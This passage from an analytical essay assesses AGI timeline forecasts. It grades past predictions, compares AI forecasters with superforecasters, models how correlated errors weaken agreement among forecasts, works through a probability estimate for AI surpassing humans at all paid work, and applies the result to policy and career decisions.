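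People who followed AI closely did little better. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027, expecting a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having original insights. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters still gave a solution in 2026 a 5% chance that summer. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

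Optimistic forecasts can also be wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did. McLau's forecast was off by about nine months and the median researcher's by 28 years, though only McLau's counts as a miss on a list of claims that failed to come true on time.

### How close AI 2027 has been

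In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. The scenario follows the course of events they thought most likely, though their median dates were later. Because it includes figures for many specific dates, they can estimate how fast AI is progressing compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that AI took a year to make the progress it makes in six months in the scenario.

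The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

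The overall figure depends on how the project averages its results. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the project averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Averaging the 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The result for METR's coding time horizons also depends on which version of the predicted path is used. The horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the graph that the project first published, but that graph contained an error, and they were slightly ahead of a corrected path.

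In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress probably explains part of the rise, but the project also dropped its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench. Some of the scenario's political predictions also failed. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 China would have brought its AI projects together and given them priority for computing power, but the forecasters saw no sign of that.

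The pace of progress is hard to convert into a date. In February the project calculated that a steady 65% pace would put the step from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasters are also grading their own scenario. They publish the predictions and results, so others can repeat the work, but they chose which measures to include.

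### Dated claims by well-known people

Several confident claims by company leaders have failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the 11 claims it tracks by September and judged one correct. It marked as missed Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

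The fourth miss is older and more relevant to work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and the ledger uses this growth as the test. Hinton was clearly wrong about the need for radiologists, but the headcount doesn't show how good the machines were, because a hospital can keep hiring radiologists after a machine has learned to read some scans better than they do.

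The one forecast that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had bet Paul Christiano that this would happen. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance.

The ledger's five claims are too few to rank anyone, and they are among the most prominent ones. Todd is kinder to the company leaders, finding them only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that something they promise within six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months. Both assessments can be right, since a claim that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the ledger but is nearly correct by Todd's standard. A year's delay matters much less to someone deciding whether to expect an event around 2030 than it did for a claim about 2025.

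A longer list comes from the annual State of AI Report (2026), which has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018. It counts 33 full hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so the hit rate doesn't show whether they were well calibrated.

### Which misses matter for all paid work

Forecasters did worst on the questions furthest from ordinary jobs. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and mathematics, where a program or another expert can check an answer. They were about right on the economy as a whole, since most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

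Firms can be slow to adopt AI, so its small effect on the economy so far isn't evidence that it can't do the work. Most forecasters who predicted small effects expected both slow adoption and limited ability, so their success doesn't show whether one or both were the cause.

But high benchmark scores don't show that AI can do the work either. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a reason to be careful about judging AI's usefulness at work by benchmarks or users' impressions.

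Revenue and the share of tasks done with AI are better evidence, because they reflect people choosing to use AI in real jobs. Both exceeded the forecasts, which suggests that AI is becoming useful faster than most people expected. But both are still small compared with what the claim predicts. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and 5.7% of tasks done with AI's help is far from all tasks done without people. The AI Digest's survey also didn't test physical work.

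### Whether to move a long-range date earlier

A forecaster whose dates have been too late several times in a row has good reason to move their other dates earlier if the same mistake affects those forecasts too. For example, if they assumed that AI progress would return to its slower pre-2024 pace when forecasting both FrontierMath and AGI, both dates need correcting.

It is much harder to say how far to move a forecast date. Suppose that in August 2025 someone had made Todd's FrontierMath forecast and had also expected AI to surpass people at all paid work in 2050. In September 2026, FrontierMath scores reached roughly the level forecast for 2030, about four years early. Moving the 2050 date four years earlier gives 2046. But the progress also took only about a fifth of the expected time, and cutting the 25-year forecast to a fifth gives 2030. We can't tell from the miss alone which correction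 is right.

The misses are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. The same few models, improved by much the same training methods, raised the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time-horizon tasks. A forecaster who misjudged those methods once would have been wrong about all three. Alexander reports that some experts see no problem with AI forecasts.

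Early surprises are also easier to see than late ones. Suppose twenty milestones each had a well-calibrated median forecast of 2040. The forecasts for any milestones AI had reached by 2026 would look like underestimates of progress, and the rest could not yet be judged. This affects forecasts of a date, such as ESPAI's 2054, but not forecasts of a score in a set year, which can be too high or too low. Since most of Todd's examples are of the second kind, the run of underestimates is real. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as in the July 2023 Metaculus forecast of "weakly general AI" by January 2026.

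Many forecasters have already adjusted for the FrontierMath results, so a reader who takes a date published in late 2026 and moves it earlier for the same reason may be counting those results twice.

How much a forecaster should revise a late date depends on the reason for it. Some people doubted that AI could produce original ideas, and after the results in mathematics they should move their dates much earlier. Others thought the last obstacles would be robots, or projects like the hospital's new records system, where nobody can check the work for months. Almost none of the scored forecasts concern those obstacles, so these people have learned much less about whether their reasons were right.

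### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. The best-known comparison with human forecasters is ForecastBench, which uses both questions from prediction sites and questions generated from data such as share prices. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time.

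The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' answers. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written before the July result, objected that headlines about AI overtaking superforecasters left out much of the detail, and argued for using AI and superforecasters together. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer.

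Direct contests between people and AI systems have had similar results. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where both answered about fifty questions on events such as elections in Nepal. Humans took the first two places, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. By November, Alexander judged that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on questions of this kind.

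The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had extended a straight line through earlier scores and projected that AI would draw level in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The July result came a few months before the central date. Extending the line further is more doubtful. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI will change society gradually, expect AI never to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend so much on chance. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* also warns against assuming that the improvement will continue.

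These contests don't test forecasts for dates many years ahead. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because all three could be making the same mistake and nobody will know until 2040. When the two systems gave 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, Alexander didn't accept the answers, because he thought such an unusual event was unlike anything the systems had been shown to forecast well.

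AI progress may be another such subject. The AI forecasters that matched the best people on elections made the same mistake as those people about the Millennium problem. It is hard to test AI forecasters on old questions, because a model trained on text from 2026 may already know how a forecast from 2016 turned out. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid this, but it would have far less to learn from and would probably forecast much worse than current systems.

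## Deciding how much weight the date around 2030 deserves

People tend to trust a date around 2030 more when several forecasts give it. That is reasonable if the forecasters could have gone wrong in different ways. If they rely on the same data, methods or people, they will probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### Counting separate sources

Suppose five sources each give a date that is typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are unrelated, dates that are too early will partly offset dates that are too late, and the average will typically be wrong by only about four and a half years. The errors offset each other less if the sources tend to miss in the same direction.

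The correlation between two sources' errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let σ² be the variance of each source's error (its average squared size), and suppose every pair of sources has the same *r*. The average of *n* sources then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For independent sources it would be σ²/*n*. Comparing the two gives the number of independent sources that would be equally informative:

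effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five sources with *r* = 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. Their average is typically wrong by about 9.2 years, hardly better than ten years for a single source.

| Sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

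However many sources a site adds, they can't be worth more than 1/*r* independent sources, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives this limit for equally accurate experts. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains that adding experts reduces the error peculiar to each of them but not the error they share.

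With suitable weights, adding a source with unrelated errors to the five correlated sources raises the effective number of independent sources from 1.2 to 2.2. A reader therefore learns more from one forecast that uses different evidence than from a dozen more questions on Metaculus.

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives, but research on language models shows that values this high can occur. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found an average correlation of 0.83 between their errors, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports that nine language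 models judging the same material provided about as much information as two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 under the formula.

In Todd's review of recent forecasts, the public, superforecasters and AI experts all underestimated progress, so they shared at least some of their error, though people may still differ from one another more than language models do.

### Where shared errors come from

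Some of the same people appear in several sources. Benjamin Todd wrote the 80,000 Hours review of forecasts, has a line on FutureSearch's chart and answers the LEAP survey. Sarma and colleagues cite Todd's review in their own review. They also thank two of the forecasters they discuss, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, for feedback.

Even a source described as independent may not be independent. Sarma and colleagues support their finding that forecasts have converged by citing "an independent European policy assessment", which judged that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND's European branch published that assessment, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), and three of its eleven authors work at the same RAND centre that produced the review by Sarma and colleagues. Both groups also reviewed the same evidence, so the European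 assessment adds little to it, though it may well be right.

Forecasters also rely on the same data. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete influence Kokotajlo, Todd and the LEAP panel, which forecasts those measurements directly. Lifland and colleagues say METR's November report was the biggest reason for their move to 2027, so an error in it would affect the whole team's dates.

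Copying can make one opinion look like several. Suppose an analyst reads the Metaculus date and publishes a similar one, a Metaculus forecaster reads the analyst's article and moves closer to it, and a website then averages the two dates. The original opinion has influenced the average at least twice. Engineers who combine readings from sensor networks have the same problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews research showing that when estimates circulate through a network and each one counts as new, the final result is overconfident.

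AI forecasters clearly do not copy one another completely. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion, and LEAP's experts differ widely from one another. Forecasts are probably less correlated within such a panel than among people who choose to forecast AGI on public websites.

Forecasters on these sites are self-selected, and having more of them doesn't correct for that. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, half expect AGI by 2035 and half expect it after 2060. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second take up forecasting, the platform gets 500 users from the first group and 50 from the second, so about 91% of its users expect AGI by 2035, compared with half the population. With a population ten times as large, the platform would have 5,500 users and the same 91%.

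A similar process may affect surveys, since people optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. Self-selection doesn't prove the early forecasters wrong. They may have taken an interest because they understood the evidence sooner.

### Reasons to trust the date

Combined forecasts from skilled generalists have matched or beaten those of experts on well-specified questions. This is the main argument for consulting forecasting platforms, and it applies best to the questions posted on them. It supports the dashboard's date for AI passing Turing tests and exams and assembling a model car more than any date for AI surpassing humans at all paid work.

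Forecasts on the platforms also change quickly. A forecaster can respond to a new model the same day, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its December 2024 survey. Speed is useful when the evidence changes every few weeks, but forecasters can also overreact. Within 17 months, the Metaculus median date for "general AI" moved back by three and a half years and then forward by three, and at least one of those moves was probably too large.

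Sarma and colleagues give most weight to the shift of different methods in the same direction. Surveyed researchers, Metaculus forecasters and models that extrapolate computing power all give earlier dates than they once did. Cotra's model originally gave a median of around 2050, and analyses using newer data give about 2030. The models use measurements of hardware and spending as well as opinion, so their errors should be less correlated with those of a survey. But their builders still have to guess important inputs, such as how much computation a human brain performs, and estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude.

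Agreement about direction is weaker than agreement about a date. The researchers' date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and is still 2116, which is no support for 2030. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction when they rate the signals available to planners. They rate the shift towards earlier dates as highly robust and specific dates as having low robustness. (The ratings are for how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurate.)

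Companies' spending is another argument for an early date. Large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025, while Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received roughly $500 million over a decade. People who risk that much money presumably believe that AI will become much more capable, but not necessarily that it will do all paid work by 2030. A company may invest because it thinks there is a 10% chance of an enormous return, or because it fears that a rival will succeed first.

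### Objections and replies

Nobody has received feedback on a long-range AGI forecast, so forecasters can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. Sarma and colleagues describe a possible result, the "moving horizon", in which forecasters always place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The data behind that pattern are limited, and recent forecasts don't fit it. With a moving horizon, Metaculus's date would have moved about a year later every year, but the expected wait fell from about 50 years in 2020 to four in July 2026.

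Although forecasters lack feedback on the final date, they can test their reasoning on earlier steps, such as benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete. This helps only if predicting those steps takes the same judgment as predicting the final date. Epoch AI's comparison is discouraging, since people who expected AGI early and those who expected it late were about equally accurate about 2025.

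Incentives are mainly a concern with forecasts from company leaders. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that AI company heads' incentives outweigh their intelligence and ability, so their dates are weak evidence. However, these leaders see models months before anyone else, and Todd found their recent predictions only a little too optimistic. Their record over six to 18 months is a reason to take their short-range predictions seriously, but it doesn't cover predictions about all human work.

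The dashboard leaves out company leaders' statements, but incentives can still affect it. Someone with a large stake in an AI company could buy contracts on early AGI to influence public opinion, and the price would be cheap to move in a market with few traders. Other traders could profit by correcting the price, though they may not bother if the profit is small and years away. Metaculus users don't bet money, so a manipulator there would need many accounts or a persuasive argument.

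Forecasts can also change what they predict. If investors believe that AGI will arrive by 2030, they fund more chips and researchers, which may make it arrive sooner. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip worked partly this way. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they missed the trend.

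This effect can make a forecast more accurate, and forecasters can allow for it. It has limits, because investors can pay for more experiments but can't make a method work by expecting it to. A forecast can also delay what it predicts, as Lifland and colleagues hope theirs will. If governments and companies agreed to the pause that Lifland and colleagues call for, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive later, and nobody would learn whether their no-slowdown forecast had been right.

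Some researchers doubt that anyone can forecast AGI, because AI doesn't improve evenly. It may be excellent at programming and poor at simple physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to beating them in the rest, or very far away, depending on what makes the last 20% hard. Sarma and colleagues reply that "all tasks at human expert level" is still a clear definition. AI meets it when it passes people in its weakest field. This answers the objection to the definition, but forecasting is still difficult in practice, because forecasters have to identify the hardest remaining task and predict progress on it, and an average benchmark score helps little with that.

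A related objection is that the field resembles a science without an agreed theory. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is and which results would count as evidence, so more data may not settle their dispute. The four researchers accept that this may be true but still see forecasts as useful, because making them forces people to state their assumptions. That is a reason to publish forecasts, but it doesn't support any particular date.

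Other sceptics think current methods will fail. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the physical world, no sensory experience and no ability to plan. But he disagrees with the AI companies more about how to reach human-level AI than about when. In October 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AGI a decade away in October 2025. Counting a decade from each statement gives 2034 and 2035, both well inside the dashboard's 80% interval.

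Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more doubtful about the whole approach. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics that AI went on to make in 2026, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus's error weakens the argument that current systems can't produce original ideas, but it doesn't resolve LeCun's doubts about the physical world.

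Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies, regulators and workers to take decades to adapt to AI. Slow adoption is compatible with an early date for what AI will be able to do. The usual reply is that very capable AI could help organisations adopt it, for example by learning a company's procedures so that staff need no retraining. Nobody has yet been able to test this with AI that capable.

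These replies justify taking an early date seriously, but not treating 2031 as the middle estimate for all economically relevant work.

### A worked estimate

On 23 May 2026, the AGI Timelines Dashboard showed a median of 2031 and an 80% interval of 2027 to 2043. The calculation below starts from that forecast and converts it into a rough probability that AI will surpass humans at all economically relevant tasks. Each of its four steps involves a judgment that another person could reasonably make differently.

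**Drawing the curve.** If each date means the end of the year, the dashboard gives a 10% chance within 1.6 years of the reading, 50% within 5.6 years and 90% within 17.6 years. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the wait by about 3.5, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by about 3.1. The two multiples are similar, so a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, fits well. The chance of the event within *t* years is

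*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/*s*)

where *m* is the median wait, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, and *s* measures the spread. To match the dashboard's three dates, *m* is 5.6, and *s* is 0.97 before the median and 0.89 after it. This gives 42% by 2030, 73% by 2035 and 95% by 2050. Choosing this curve is the first judgment, though another smooth curve through the same points would change the figures for 2030 and 2035 by only a few points.

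The dashboard's questions are about tests, so the wait for AI to surpass humans at all economically relevant work should be longer. To correct for this, multiplying the forecast wait makes more sense than adding a fixed number of years, because if AI passes the tests very soon, it is probably improving quickly and will master the remaining work sooner too.

Two comparisons help in choosing the multiple. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected to wait about three and a half times as long for "general AI" as for "weakly general AI". In the LEAP survey, the median expert's wait for AGI was about five times the wait for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks. A multiple of three is a judgment, set lower than both because the dashboard already includes "general AI" and a later step accounts for the panel's slower view. It moves the median to early 2043 and gives a 9% chance by 2030, 28%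 by 2035 and 66% by 2050.

If a site narrowed its interval by assuming that its five sources had independent errors, but those errors had a correlation of 0.8, the interval should be about twice as wide (the square root of 4.2). Mixtures and quantile averaging don't narrow the interval by assuming independence, so doubling an interval produced by either method would widen it too much. However, neither method allows for a mistake that every source makes.

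Recent experience is a reason to widen the interval somewhat. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasters felt "somewhat more confident" after improving their model. Less than three months later METR reported a speed-up that the model had given less than a 4% chance. Increasing *s* by a quarter, which is a judgment, leaves the median unchanged and gives 14% by 2030, 32% by 2035 and 63% by 2050. The chance by 2030 rises because a shared mistake could be in either direction.

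The Forecasting Research Institute's May 2026 panel figures, which don't assume that AGI comes before 2100, give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The institute published no figures for 2030 or 2035, but extending the same type of curve backwards gives about 2% by 2030 and 11% by 2035.

Those figures cover only non-physical work. Adamczewski's analysis of the researcher survey, which also covers physical work, doesn't reach 20% until 2048. Lengthening the panel's wait by a quarter to allow for physical work moves its 20% date to 2043, about halfway between its original date and 2048. The size of this adjustment is another judgment. The adjusted probabilities are 1% by 2030, 7% by 2035 and 32% by 2050.

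The last judgment is how much weight to give each curve when mixing the two. A reader impressed by the platforms' quick reactions, and by how often slower forecasters have been wrong, might give the platform-based curve 75%. A reader more worried about self-selection, or about basing a forecast for all work on a few tests, might give it 25%.

| Step | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
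| Dashboard's curve for its own tests | 42% | 73% | 95% | Lognormal shape |
| Corrected for the event | 9% | 28% | 66% | Wait three times as long |
| Widened for shared error | 14% | 32% | 63% | Spread a quarter larger |
| Panel's curve, including physical work | 1% | 7% | 32% | Shape before 2039; wait a quarter longer |
| Blend with 75% on the platforms | 11% | 26% | 55% | Weight |
| Blend with 25% on the platforms | 5% | 14% | 40% | Weight |

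The two weightings give blended medians of about 2047 and 2058. Under both, AI is unlikely to surpass people at all economically relevant work by 2030, but the chance is not negligible.

The correction for the event affects the result more than any other step. If the multiple were two instead of three, the blend that gives the platforms 75% of the weight would yield 18% by 2030, 36% by 2035 and 65% by 2050. The results would be roughly the same if the multiple stayed at three but the dashboard's median had moved from the end of 2031 to early 2030. Both starting curves date from May 2026, so a reader who accepts METR's November estimate has good reason to prefer these higher figures.

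Even the first digit of each of these numbers depends on judgment. The calculation is still more useful than quoting 2031, because someone who disagrees with a step can change it and see how much difference it makes.

### Planning for a range of dates

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat AGI forecasts as military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a war because it is plausible and would be very damaging, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

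The four researchers' triggers for revising a plan include AI automating more than half of AI research and AI completing several-week software projects on its own. Outsiders can't easily check how much research is automated, because most of the evidence belongs to the AI companies. Anthropic has published figures on the automation of its own research tasks, but a government would need a way to verify them.

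A trigger of this kind should start a review rather than an automatic response, because people argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but none of these results alone has changed policy dramatically.

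A plan also needs triggers for moving the date later. Sarma and colleagues list conditions that could bring a long slowdown, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit and a public backlash. If companies spent ten times as much on training and their models barely improved at unfamiliar tasks, a planner should give the later curve more weight.

The researchers match different policies to different evidence:

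- **Security** should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, even before a company releases it. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists.
- **Research funding and training** should continue steadily, because programmes take years to produce results and stopping and restarting them is expensive.
- **Help for workers** can respond to job losses and falling wages, but governments have to build the systems first. Better unemployment insurance and retraining can take years of legislation and administration.

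The worked estimate matters least for security planning. AI could become dangerous in biology or hacking long before it surpasses people at all paid work, so security planners need forecasts of those specific abilities rather than the 11% or 5% probability by 2030.

Independent testing of AI and technical expertise in government are worth paying for whether AI surpasses people in 2030 or 2060. The weighting matters for measures that are useful only if the date is early. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance that it will be needed is greater than *C*/*L*.

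Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a system for supporting displaced workers, and the system would prevent $15 billion in losses if AI surpassed people at all work by 2030 but would otherwise be wasted. The system is worth building if the probability of that outcome is above 1/15, or about 7%, so the government should build it at 11% but not at 5%. If the system would prevent $50 billion in losses, the threshold falls to 2% and the government should build it at either probability. If it would prevent only $5 billion, the threshold rises to 20% and the government should not build it at either.

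Sarma and colleagues warn against using this reasoning carelessly. If the imagined disaster is large enough, almost any precaution looks worthwhile, and its drawbacks are easy to overlook. Rules written too early can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage useful research without anyone being able to count how much was lost. In the example, the government should compare the system with what $1 billion would achieve in schools or hospitals, and check whether part of the system would be useful even if AI developed slowly.

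Decisions about longer commitments depend on the later columns of the table. Someone starting ten years of medical training in 2026 faces a 26% or 14% chance, depending on the weighting, that AI will be able to do all the work better by the end of 2035. Neither chance is high enough to make the training pointless, especially as hospitals may keep employing doctors even then. The weighting could still determine the choice between two careers that the person likes equally, if one takes three years to enter and the other takes ten.

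The decision is closer for a university considering a new law school that needs until 2050 to repay its cost. If the school would succeed only while people remained better than AI at some paid work, its chance of lasting until then is 45% with most of the weight on the platforms and 60% with most of it on the panel. A university that needs at least an even chance would therefore open the school only under the second weighting. But legal work is mostly non-physical, and AI could surpass lawyers many years before it surpasses roofers, so the university should use a forecast for legal work and expect a lower chance of success under either weighting.
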